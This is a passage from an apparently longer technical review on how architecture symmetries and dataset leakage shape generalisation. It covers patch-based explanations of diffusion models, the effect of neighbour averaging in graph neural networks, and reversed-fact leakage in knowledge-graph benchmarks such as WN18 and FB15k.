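The patch theory's score of 0.303 on CIFAR-10 is far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for a U-Net. A poor re-implementation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the memorising score, which involves no patches, also fell, from 0.41 to −0.549. The two groups used different U-Nets and different numbers of steps, and one reported medians while the other reported means. They may also have calculated r² differently. The scores can therefore be compared only within each study.

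The new predictor does not need patch sizes from a trained network, but it does need a threshold for deciding which pixels each mask includes. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, changing this threshold moved r² between 0.396 and 0.773. Although the new predictor matches the network's pixels better than the patch theory does, its images are closer to the training data than the network's are. On CIFAR-10, Lukoianov and colleagues measured an average distance to the nearest training image of 0.040 for their predictor, 0.079 for a trained network and 0.094 for the patch theory.

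The two groups agree more about symmetry than about locality. Adding translation symmetry to the new predictor made it slower but no more accurate. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, another patch-based account, also reports closer matches to trained networks than earlier methods, and Kamb and Ganguli describe its model as non-equivariant. In ordinary networks that pad image edges with zeros, locality appears to account for most of the novelty and translation symmetry for a small part.

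### Pictures made of discrete tokens

Some diffusion models work with tokens from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous brightness values. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two kinds of these models. In one, uniform diffusion, noise replaces some tokens with random ones. The perfect model again memorises. When Bechara and colleagues ran it, at least 98.8 per cent of the tokens in every result matched the nearest training image.

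For a model with locality and translation symmetry, they proved that the best prediction gives each training patch a weight of

e^(−βd), with β = log(1 + aK / (1 − a))

Here d is the number of positions at which the training patch differs from the noisy one, K is the number of possible values, and a is now the probability that noise left a token alone. The predicted probability of a value is the share of the total weight on patches with that value at their centre. For black-and-white pictures, each mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3 when a = 0.5. When a = 0.9, it divides the weight by 19, so the closest patches dominate.

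Trained convolutional networks followed this formula closely when their windows were small. On CIFAR-10, with eight possible values per token, network and formula agreed on the most probable value 92 per cent of the time for windows of 3 by 3 tokens, but only 82 per cent for 7 by 7. Bechara and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data covering a smaller share of the possible patches. The 5,000 training images contain about 5 million patches of either size, out of 134 million possible 3 by 3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 by 7 patches. More training data narrowed the gap. Because the architecture fixed the size of the window, these tests can't show whether an unrestricted network would have become local.

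The theory fails for masked diffusion, in which noise hides tokens instead of changing them. Every visible token is therefore correct, so the best local and equivariant model uses only training patches that match all the visible tokens. If no patch matches, the formula gives no prediction. Trained networks still produce sensible outputs in these cases, so locality and equivariance are not enough to explain how they generalize.

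Bechara and colleagues suggest that a network would need infinitely large internal values to rule out every imperfect match, so in practice near matches keep some influence. To model this, they reused the weights for uniform diffusion but fitted β to the trained network. For eight-valued CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 windows, this reduced the divergence between predicted and actual probabilities (zero means they are identical) from 4.20 to 0.11. They write that the fitted version is more accurate at every window size, but on MNIST with 3 by 3 windows the exact rule did slightly better, at 0.0011 against 0.0015. These comparisons include only cases where some training patch matched exactly, so they don't test the fitted rule on cases without an exact match, where the original formula fails. The fitted β also has to change with window size, from 4.4 at 3 by 3 to 1.6 at 7 by 7 on the same data. They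 think that the architecture and training process determine its value, but they have no formula that predicts it.

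## How much of a graph network's accuracy comes from averaging over neighbours?

Like a convolutional image generator, a graph network combines a symmetry with locality. Its answers don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, and in each layer a node receives information only from its neighbours. But much of its accuracy on standard datasets comes simply from averaging each node's features with those of its neighbours, which often have the same label.

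### One layer of message passing

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks Are Inherently Good Generalizers*, write a message-passing layer as two steps:

mᵤ = Σᵥ aᵤᵥ hᵥ

new hᵤ = ψ(mᵤ)

hᵥ is the list of numbers that represents node v, and the sum runs over node u and its neighbours. The coefficients aᵤᵥ usually depend only on the graph. The function ψ is an ordinary network layer that applies the same trainable weights to every node. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), aᵤᵥ = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. If a node and its three neighbours all have three neighbours, every coefficient is 1/4 and the first step is a plain average.

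Without the averaging over neighbours, the layers form a plain network that classifies each node from its own features. It doesn't use the node numbers either, so it has the same renumbering symmetry as the graph network. Any difference in accuracy between the two must come from the links.

Unlike renumbering the nodes, averaging over neighbours isn't a symmetry in the strict sense, because many different sets of values have the same average and so it can't be reversed. The renumbering symmetry by itself does little for held-out nodes. It forces two nodes to get the same answer only if some renumbering puts one in the other's place and leaves every feature and link unchanged, which should be rare in real data.

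Averaging can help a lot, depending on how often neighbours have the same label. Suppose nodes of one class have a feature value of 1, nodes of the other class have −1, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every value. A classifier that uses only the sign of a node's value is right 84 per cent of the time. If it first averages each node's value with those of three neighbours, the standard deviation of the noise halves, but the signal now depends on how many of those neighbours have the node's label.

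| Neighbours with the same label | Average signal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 of 3 | −0.5 | 16% |

A graph is homophilous if its links mostly join nodes with the same label, and heterophilous if they mostly join nodes with different labels. Only a network trained with averaging could learn to reverse its answer in the last row.

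### Adding the graph only at test time

To measure what averaging contributes, Yang and colleagues trained a plain network on the nodes' features without it, then kept the weights and inserted the averaging steps between the layers for the test. They compared this network with a GCN of the same size that averaged during both training and testing. Neither model saw the test nodes or their links during training.

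One of their datasets, Cora, consists of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven fields. The table gives test accuracy on Cora and nine other graphs. The last six are heterophilous, meaning that linked nodes tend to have different labels.

| Graph | Plain network | Averaging added at test time | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.3% | 75.9% | 74.8% |
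| Citeseer | 56.2% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 75.6% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Coauthor CS | 87.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Chameleon | 49.6% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Squirrel | 29.2% | 36.4% | 41.2% |
| Film | 36.4% | 29.8% | 29.9% |
| Cornell | 78.9% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Texas | 76.8% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Wisconsin | 83.5% | 66.7% | 63.9% |

On the first four graphs, adding averaging to a network trained without links gave essentially the same accuracy as a GCN. The GCN's score on Cora is therefore inflated if taken as evidence that training taught the network how to use citations. The citations matter, but the architecture determines how the network uses them.

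On Film, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, averaging lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points, and the GCN scored about as low. Averaging raised accuracy on Chameleon and Squirrel, even though both are heterophilous. Squirrel is also the only graph in the table where training with the links clearly improved accuracy, by about 5 points.

Accuracy also depends on the number of rounds of averaging. In another experiment on Cora, Yang and colleagues did all the averaging before the first trained layer. Accuracy was 73.5 per cent after two rounds, 76.2 after eight and 53.6 after 128, close to the plain network's 52.6. Many rounds of averaging make the nodes nearly indistinguishable. The accuracy of a network that also averaged during training fell even lower, to 47.6 per cent.

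On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers in 40 subject areas, test-time averaging closed only about 60 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the plain network and the matching graph network. The plain network scored 53.9 per cent, averaging raised this to 62.7, and the graph network scored 68.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that large graphs need a more expressive network, and they point out that the plain network also fitted its training data less well. But on OGBN-Products, which has 2.4 million nodes, the difference in training loss was even larger, and test-time averaging closed 93 per cent of the gap in accuracy. Neither size nor training loss seems to be the whole explanation.

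Yang and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on the kernel description of very wide networks, in which a network's output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Training sets the weights and the architecture sets the features, so test-time averaging keeps the plain network's weights but applies them to a graph network's features. The outputs of both kinds of network become closer to linear as inputs move further from the training data, but the bound Yang and colleagues prove allows this to happen more slowly in the averaging network. They argue that this smoother transition could help with test nodes just outside the training range.

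They acknowledge that the bound doesn't guarantee better generalization and that the close match with trained graph networks needs more explanation. A further weakness is that the bound depends on how many neighbours a node has and how much their features differ, but not on their labels, so it can't explain why the same operation adds 21 points on Cora and removes 14 on Texas. The simple calculation with noisy features can explain this difference because it depends on whether neighbours share a label.

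Some of the benefit may also come from memorising the training nodes. A test node can have training nodes as neighbours, and averaging then mixes in features that the network has already learned to classify. Label propagation stores the training labels and spreads them through the graph without using features, which makes it a rough counterpart of the symmetric memoriser. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, Lou and Gilbert, 2024) lists label propagation scores from earlier work of 70.8 per cent on Amazon Computers and 86.6 on Coauthor Physics, compared with 82.6 and 92.8 for a GCN.

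### Untrained graph networks

Message passing can produce useful features before any training. Even with random weights, nodes tend to get similar values if they share many neighbours and different values if their surroundings differ. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) illustrated this with the friendships among 34 members of a karate club, where an untrained three-layer GCN placed members of the same community near each other.

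*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that untrained networks were competitive with trained ones at classifying whole graphs, such as proteins. Their performance depended on width, as it did for the untrained convolutional networks that Kazemian and colleagues compared with brain activity. With 128 units per layer, one untrained design was still competitive with its trained version, but another was less so.

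How the random weights mix features also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracies of 85.6, 62.8 and 67.7 per cent on three graph-classification datasets for networks that kept one set of random weights. Drawing new weights on every pass lowered these to 74.0, 57.9 and 60.3 per cent, although the scores varied by 5 to 8 points between runs. The paper's preferred design also draws new weights on every pass, but they only rescale the features without mixing them. This design was about as accurate as fully trained networks.

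### Networks that ignore the links

An untrained graph network still uses the links, so its score can't separate their contribution from that of the node features. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by using baselines that ignore links. It reports more than 47,000 experiments with five graph networks on nine datasets, four of molecules and five of social networks. For most of the molecular datasets, the baseline counted the atoms of each type and passed the counts to a small network. For the other datasets, it had the form g(h(x₁) + h(x₂) + …), the same as the small addition model that can't distinguish 5 + 9 from 9 + 5. Both baselines ignore node numbering, as the graph networks do.

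None of the five graph networks beat the baseline on D&D, PROTEINS or ENZYMES, three of the chemical datasets. Errica and colleagues suggest that the links may not matter for these tasks, or that the networks may have failed to use them well. They consider a clear win over the baseline strong evidence that a network has used the links.

In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) ruled out a third possibility, that the baselines had better architectures, by training the same network once with the real links and once with none. The network trained with links could have ignored them by setting the weights on its neighbours' values to zero, yet removing the links improved accuracy on PROTEINS and ENZYMES. Removing them also raised accuracy from 94.5 to 97.5 per cent on an artificial task where the links were random and the label depended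 only on the sum of the node features.

Their theory shows how a network can fit such data perfectly and still depend on the links. Consider a single layer that adds up all the nodes, with one set of weights for each node's own features and another for its neighbours'. Suppose that every node in the training graphs has r neighbours. Training then makes the second set of weights r times the first, so a node with d neighbours counts in proportion to

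1 + rd

If r is 10, every training node counts 101 times as much as an isolated node would. This does no harm when all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and the paper proves that the network makes no errors on graphs where every node has some other fixed number of neighbours. But in a graph that mixes isolated and well-connected nodes, the network gives the isolated ones almost no weight. The paper also proves that, for some choices of training and test graphs, the error stays at or above 25 per cent even with unlimited training data. In both results, training and test labels follow the same rule and the renumbering symmetry holds.

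### The benchmark debate of 2025 and 2026

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that poor benchmarks will make graph learning irrelevant. In one test, they replaced the bonds of molecules with a Cayley graph, a fixed, regular pattern of links that contains no information about the task. This is similar to a wrong-group control. The table shows the range of scores for three graph networks, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

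| Dataset | No links | Real bonds | Cayley graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLHIV | 63.8 | 67.2–69.7 | 67.8–68.6 |
| MOLBBBP | 64.9 | 64.1–66.7 | 58.4–61.6 |
| MOLBACE | 51.8 | 53.2–63.2 | 56.9–62.8 |

The Cayley graph matched or beat the real bonds in five of the nine comparisons. On MOLHIV, links improved the score, but which links were used made little difference. On MOLBBBP, the wrong links lowered the score, and the real bonds scored at most 2 points higher than no links. Each score averages only three runs, and some of the MOLBACE scores varied by more than 7 points between runs, so the differences there are uncertain.

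The baselines may be too weak. Katsman and colleagues tuned plain networks carefully and raised their accuracy on Amazon Computers from 44.9 to 82.6 per cent, the same as the GCN's. On Cora, tuning raised accuracy from 61.6 to only 69.4 per cent, compared with the GCN's 81.3. They suggest that the features of some datasets already contain much of the information in the links. But they took the graph networks' scores from earlier papers instead of tuning those networks again, so the comparison favours the plain ones.

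This also affects how to read Yang and colleagues' experiment, where a plain network reached just 63.1 per cent accuracy on Amazon Computers. They trained it on 20 labelled nodes per class, and a different number of labels could account for some of the difference. If a plain network could have done better, they overstated the gain from averaging on that graph, though their finding that test-time averaging matches a trained GCN would still hold.

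Graph networks can also improve without any change to the averaging. *Position* reports that a basic GCN had an accuracy of 44.4 per cent on Roman-empire, a heterophilous graph, while a GCN in an earlier study reached 73.7 per cent. The earlier study's GCN had two extra trainable layers after each averaging step, along with other changes to the surrounding network.

In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results for Cornell, no graph method beat the best known score for a plain network. That comparison is demanding, because the best score may come from a later paper. Still, 42.4 per cent of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five major groups of benchmarks included the older heterophilous graphs, such as Cornell, Texas and Squirrel. Ritzert calls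 this trend alarming and lists small size and leakage of test data among these graphs' other problems. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) tests the datasets themselves by perturbing 13 of them and checking whether performance changes.

### Learning the Bellman–Ford algorithm

For some tasks, a graph network can learn an algorithm that works on graphs of any size. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. At each step, it updates every node v by the rule

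new dᵥ = min(dᵤ + wᵤᵥ)

where dᵤ is the best distance found so far for node u, wᵤᵥ is the length of the link from u to v, and the minimum runs over v and its neighbours. If one neighbour is 4 from the start along a link of length 5, and another is 7 from the start along a link of length 1, the new distance is the smaller of 9 and 8. After K steps, the algorithm has found the shortest routes that use at most K links.

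Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied a message-passing network that takes a minimum over neighbours instead of an average. They proved that a low enough training loss on a particular set of small graphs, nearly all of them simple chains, guarantees that the network carries out K steps of a shortest-path algorithm on any graph whose links have a total length below the constant that marks unreached nodes. The loss is the average error plus a penalty for each non-zero weight. If it is within a small amount ε of its minimum, every answer is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct one, where M is the number of nodes that count towards the training error.

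The proof first finds the smallest number of non-zero weights that can carry out K steps. The training graphs rule out anything smaller, and the penalty rules out anything larger. With no weights to spare, the network reduces to K updates of the form

new hᵥ = μ × min(hᵤ + νwᵤᵥ)

with just two adjustable numbers, μ and ν, in each update. The other training graphs then force these numbers to values that reproduce the algorithm. The number of nodes plays no part, because the same rule runs at every node.

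The theorem applies only if training reaches a low enough loss, and it doesn't prove that training will. Nerem and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network and two steps of the algorithm. They penalised the total size of the weights, which is easier to minimise than the number of non-zero ones. The average relative error was 0.006 on graphs with up to 200 nodes. Without the penalty it was 0.288, even though the network had the same symmetry and took the same minimum over neighbours, so the architecture explains only part of the accuracy.

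On sparser graphs of 1,000 nodes, the errors were 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.0183 without. Longer routes need more steps, so Nerem and colleagues also ran each network three times in succession, for six steps in total. The error rose only slightly with the penalty, to 0.0041, but reached 0.0951 without it. A two-step test alone would have greatly overstated how close the unpenalised network was to having learned the algorithm.

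### Connectivity and the degree shortcut

A simpler question is whether any path joins two nodes. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to answer it for every pair of nodes in random 20-node graphs. The transformers got almost every held-out random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate ten-node groups in which each node links to all the others in its group.

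A two-layer model could have solved the test, because two layers can cover 9 links, the longest distance in a chain of ten nodes. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer combines three copies of its current information about which nodes connect. Each layer therefore triples the distance the model can cover, so L layers reach 3ᴸ links. The researchers proved that suitable weights solve every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ links apart, and that any such model with non-negative weights fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained models had the same limits even without that restriction. With two layers they were over 99 per cent accurate up to 9 links, and with three layers up to 27.

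To find out why it didn't, Ye and colleagues worked out which weights make each layer of the simplified model equivariant to renumbering. These weights have exactly two parts. One follows links from node to node, which is the correct algorithm. The other ignores paths and uses the nodes' degrees (their numbers of links), so it tends to treat two nodes with many links as connected. This is often right in a random graph, where well-linked nodes usually belong to the same large component, but if a graph consists of two separate groups of well-linked nodes, it is wrong for every pair with one node in each group.

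Renumbering symmetry therefore allows both the algorithm and the shortcut, and the training data determine which one the model learns. If connected nodes in the training graphs are often too far apart for the algorithm to reach, only the shortcut can reduce the error on those pairs. Training suppresses the shortcut when all connected nodes are within reach, because it then mainly joins nodes that have no path between them. When Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs with distances over 9, standard two-layer transformers succeeded on the chains and improved on the fully linked groups. Too strict a limit also caused problems, as a one-layer model that can reach 3 links failed on chains with that distance when its training graphs contained only distances of up to 2.

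The shortest-path theorem of Nerem and colleagues covers graphs with any number of nodes. The transformers that Ye and colleagues studied for connectivity take a table with one row and one column per node, so a model trained on 20-node graphs can't process a 21-node graph. The proven limit for these transformers is on the distance between nodes, so a graph with more nodes but short paths would need no extra layers.

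*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) describes a solution that is even more specific to its training graph. Its transformers train on a single directed graph, with a separate symbol for each node. If the graph is a grid, a transformer can learn each node's coordinates and compare them to decide whether one node can reach another. This is harder if the graph consists of separate chains, because no single ordering of the nodes shows which ones connect. Coordinates learned for one grid don't apply to a different graph, so a perfect score on held-out pairs from that grid would not show that the transformer can search for a path.

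## Why did models that cannot tell subject from object score well on knowledge graphs?

A knowledge graph stores facts as named, directed links between things such as people, films and words. DistMult, a popular model for predicting missing facts in these graphs, cannot represent the direction of a link. It still scored close to models without this limitation on two standard test sets, even though most facts are false in reverse. This happened because many of the test facts were reversed training facts, and few test questions would have exposed the model's inability to represent direction.

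### Triples and rankings

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, born in, Ulm). Knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, note that Freebase, a large graph of general facts, had no place of birth for over 70 per cent of the people in it. Link prediction is the task of inferring missing facts from those already in the graph.

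The usual test turns each held-out triple, such as (Einstein, born in, Ulm), into two questions, (Einstein, born in, ?) and (?, born in, Ulm). The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and researchers record the rank of the right one. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the right answer ranks first, and Hits@10 is the share for which it ranks in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Many questions have several correct answers, so researchers normally use filtered ranks, which skip any other answer that the dataset lists as true.

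### DistMult's formula

DistMult comes from *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014). It gives every entity and every relation a list of numbers and scores a triple by

score(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

where h, r and t are the lists for the subject, the relation and the object. Suppose h is (2, −1), r is (1, 3) and t is (3, 1). The score is 2 × 1 × 3 + (−1) × 3 × 1 = 3. With subject and object swapped it is 3 × 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 × (−1), which is also 3. The order of multiplication never matters, so this is a built-in symmetry, like that of the network that cannot tell 5 + 9 from 9 + 5. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls the assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic", but according to Rossi and colleagues the same work showed that a carefully tuned DistMult could match the best models of the time.

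The symmetry carries over to the rankings. Suppose the training set contains (begin, verb group, start), which links two verbs of similar meaning, and the test query is (start, verb group, ?). DistMult gives each candidate the same score for this query as for the training query (?, verb group, start). If the model has learned to rank "begin" first for the training query, it also ranks "begin" first for the test query, apart from any effect of the filter.

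### Reversed facts in WN18 and FB15k

Most early work used two datasets. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and FB15k comes from Freebase. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) counted the test triples whose reverse was in the training set. These made up 93.2 per cent of the test set in WN18 (4,658 of 5,000) and 70.3 per cent in FB15k. A random split would produce almost exactly the WN18 figure, because nearly every WN18 triple has a reverse and the training set holds 93.4 per cent of the data. The coverage formula for orbits of two also gives 93.4 per cent.

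Akrami and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that applies when one relation's pairs, reversed, overlap with another's by more than 80 per cent. The rule answers questions about either relation by reversing stored facts about the other. It reached 96.4 per cent Hits@1 on WN18, compared with 94.6 for the best of the embedding models they ran, a class that includes DistMult. On FB15k the rule scored 71.6 per cent and the best embedding model 73.8. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) had already found that a similar rule beat every model they listed on WN18, with an MRR of 0.963.

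Reversed facts also help models without DistMult's symmetry. ConvE, the convolutional network that Dettmers and colleagues introduced, processes the subject and relation together and compares the result with the object, so swapping the two entities generally changes its score. Akrami and colleagues measured ConvE's filtered MRR on FB15k as 0.734 on relations with redundant triples and 0.454 on those without. The gap shows how much leaked facts help a model that has to learn to reverse them, although some of the gap comes from plain duplicates, where two relations record the same fact in the same direction.

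Leakage also changed which models looked best. TransE, an older model, treats a relation as a step from one entity to another, so that h + r should be close to t. In one set of runs by Akrami and colleagues, DistMult beat TransE on FB15k, with an MRR of 0.423 against 0.391. On FB15k-237, a version without the reversed relations, TransE beat DistMult, with 0.288 against 0.238.

### Symmetric relations and inverse pairs

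DistMult's architecture fully handles only one of the two kinds of reversed facts in WN18, those from symmetric relations. Three of the 18 relations are symmetric: "derivationally related form" (such as "question" and "inquire"), "verb group" and "similar to". Swapping the subject and object of a true triple in these relations gives another true triple, and DistMult assigns both the same score whatever its weights.

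Fourteen other relations form seven inverse pairs. A hypernym is a broader term and a hyponym a narrower one, so (cat, hypernym, feline) implies (feline, hyponym, cat). DistMult gives these two triples the same score only if its lists for "hypernym" and "hyponym" are equal. The architecture doesn't force them to be equal, but training encourages it because the two relations link the same pairs. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) plotted the relation lists of a trained DistMult and found that opposite relations had very similar lists. DistMult therefore needs both its built-in symmetry and this learned equality to succeed on inverse pairs.

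The same paper compares DistMult with ComplEx, an extension that uses complex numbers so that swapping subject and object can change the score. The table gives the filtered MRR for some of WN18's relations.

| Relation | DistMult | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Verb group | 0.897 | 0.936 |
| Instance hypernym | 0.943 | 0.965 |
| Hypernym | 0.791 | 0.953 |
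| Hyponym | 0.710 | 0.946 |
| Has part | 0.753 | 0.933 |

DistMult nearly matches ComplEx on the symmetric relations but falls behind on "hypernym", "hyponym" and "has part", probably because these relations form chains. For the question (feline, hypernym, ?), the right answer is the next broader term, but DistMult also gives "cat" a high score because it has learned that "cat" and "feline" belong together under this relation. The filter doesn't remove "cat", since cats are not a broader category than felines. DistMult does well on "instance hypernym", which links individual things to their class, as in (Yellowstone River, instance hypernym, river). The Yellowstone River has no instances of its own that could outrank the right answer. Across all of WN18, DistMult ranks the right answer in the top ten for 93.6 per cent of questions but first for only 72.8 per cent, which fits this explanation.

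### Sorting test questions by the rule that explains them

Meilicke, Fink and colleagues (2018), in *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion*, measured how much of each test set the two forms account for. Their program, RuleN, learned short logical rules from the training set, and they kept the rules that held more than half the time. For each test question, they applied these rules in order of reliability and labelled the question by the first rule that gave the right answer.

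On WN18, symmetry rules explained 21.4 per cent of the test questions and inverse pairs explained 72.5 per cent, leaving 6.1 per cent unexplained. On the more varied FB15k, symmetry rules explained only 7.2 per cent, while rules that equate two relations, mostly inverses, explained about 60 per cent. DistMult's built-in symmetry alone therefore accounts for much less of these test sets than the total number of reversed facts suggests.

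Meilicke and colleagues tested three embedding models that can represent direction, but they did not test DistMult. The table shows Hits@1 on the symmetry questions and on all questions.

| System | WN18, symmetry | WN18, all | FB15k, symmetry | FB15k, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleN | 99.9% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| HolE | 98.1% | 93.3% | 4.6% | 36.6% |
| RESCAL | 87.8% | 74.9% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
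| TransE | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

HolE scored 93.3 per cent on WN18, almost all of it from questions that could be answered by reversing a stored fact. On the remaining questions, it scored 1.1 per cent.

*On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a geometric explanation for TransE's zeros. If h + r has to be close to t and t + r close to h, training pushes r towards zero. The entity nearest to h + r is then h, so TransE's first answer is the entity already in the question. The right answer usually ranks soon after, and TransE's Hits@10 on the WN18 symmetry questions was 98.8 per cent. The same model can therefore look useless or nearly perfect at symmetric relations, depending only on the metric.

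### Why the ranking test rarely punishes a lost direction

Wang and colleagues give the example of (H. Simon, nominated for, Nobel Prize). If DistMult gives this triple a high score, it gives the same score to the claim that the Nobel Prize was nominated for Herbert Simon. This error doesn't lower its test results, because the ranking test builds its questions from true triples and so never includes the question of what the Nobel Prize was nominated for. Each question already gives the direction of the relation. About 90 per cent of FB15k's relations link different types of thing, so few of its questions contain the competing answers that lower DistMult's score on hypernyms.

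A score from this test is fair evidence that a model can answer sensible questions. But it overstates how well the model can add facts to a graph, because DistMult would add a false triple with every true one of this kind. To test how well models add facts, Wang and colleagues had each model rank every possible pair of entities for a relation, leaving out the training and validation triples. They then counted the test triples among the first 100 pairs for the five most frequent relations in WN18.

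| Relation | DistMult | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | 100 | 100 |
| Hyponym | 1 | 99 |
| Hypernym | 0 | 99 |
| Member meronym | 0 | 74 |
| Member holonym | 0 | 74 |

The built-in symmetry can explain both the 100 and the zeros. A trained DistMult gives its highest scores to training triples and therefore to their mirrors. This test removes the training triples but not the mirrors. For a symmetric relation, a mirror that remains is usually a test triple and counts as correct. For hypernyms, the mirrors are false, and there are enough of them to fill the first 100 places. Over all relations, weighted by their number of test triples, DistMult found 9.7 per cent and ComplEx 87.7 per cent. On the ordinary test in the same study, DistMult had an MRR of 0.790 and ComplEx 0.940.

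The problem also appears in data with known false facts. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* describes an artificial graph of 30 entities with two relations, one symmetric and one whose truth value always flips when subject and object are swapped. The training set contained the reverse of every held-out fact, so a model could work out each answer by copying or negating the reversed fact's truth value. DistMult succeeded only on the symmetric relation, while ComplEx succeeded on both. The second relation serves the same purpose as subtraction in tests of modular arithmetic.

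### What WN18RR removed and what it kept

Dettmers and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using WN18 and FB15k. To replace WN18, they made WN18RR by keeping one relation from each inverse pair, which left 11 relations. Their reversal rule's MRR dropped from 0.963 on WN18 to 0.35 on WN18RR. That is still high for a rule that can only reverse facts, since DistMult and ConvE both scored 0.43 on WN18RR.

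The rule still works because WN18RR kept the symmetric relations and allowed a triple to be in the test set while its mirror was in training. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged this and gave "similar to" as an example, but that relation has only three test triples. Nearly all the leakage comes from "derivationally related form", which has 1,074 of the 3,134 test triples. Akrami and colleagues found that 1,052 test triples, or 33.6 per cent, had their mirror in training. Their own reversal rule scored 34.8 per cent Hits@1 on the whole test set and 97.9 per cent on the three symmetric relations.

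*Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (2019) reports Hits@10 on WN18RR for each relation. MuRE, in the last column, combines multiplication with a TransE-style step and was the best model in the comparison.

| Relation | Test triples | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | 1,074 | 96% | 97% |
| Verb group | 39 | 97% | 97% |
| Also see | 56 | 67% | 73% |
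| Instance hypernym | 122 | 47% | 54% |
| Member meronym | 253 | 30% | 39% |
| Has part | 172 | 28% | 35% |
| Hypernym | 1,251 | 19% | 28% |
| All, including three small relations | 3,134 | 51% | 57% |

Without the first two relations, DistMult's total would fall from 51 to about 26 per cent and MuRE's from 57 to about 35. The symmetric relations raise both scores and make the two models look more alike than they are on the other relations. Hypernyms are also hard for models that can represent direction, so DistMult's 19 per cent isn't due to its symmetry alone. *ExpressivE* (2022) reports MRRs between 0.159 and 0.189 for three later models on hypernyms. ComplEx had reached 0.953 on the same relation in WN18, where the training data contained most of the answers in reverse.

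Akrami and colleagues object that predicting symmetric facts is an artificial task, because WordNet's symmetric facts enter these datasets in both directions at once and nobody would need to predict one direction from the other. They add that a reversed fact could be a useful clue for some correlated relations that are less tightly linked.

The repaired version of FB15k, FB15k-237, drops the redundant relations, but it also leaves out every test triple whose two entities were already directly linked in training, which causes a different problem. Meilicke and colleagues illustrate it with the question of who murdered John. The answer can never be his wife, brother or boss, because the training set would already link them to him. This holds even if the training set contains many murders by relatives, so a model that learns this pattern scores lower. When Meilicke and colleagues removed all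 the one-step rules from one rule-based system, its Hits@10 on FB15k-237 rose by about 2 percentage points.

### Current benchmarks

WN18RR and FB15k-237 remain the standard tests. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes them as corrected versions without the leakage. In *KGATE*, Loire, Brière and colleagues (2026) use both to compare their software with six other libraries. KGATE includes tools for controlling leakage, a problem they consider poorly explored in this field.

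*Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) follows the common practice of reporting filtered rankings on FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10. It states that removing inverse relations protects the first two datasets from leakage, but this does not protect the third of WN18RR's triples whose relations are symmetric. YAGO3-10 has a similar flaw. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples had a duplicate in training, mainly because "is affiliated to" and "plays for" record nearly the same facts about athletes. They made a cleaned version that addresses this duplication, keeps only one triple from each symmetric pair in training, and drops test triples with symmetric relations if their entities are directly linked in training. In one set of runs, DistMult's MRR fell from 0.51 on the original to 0.192 on the cleaned version.

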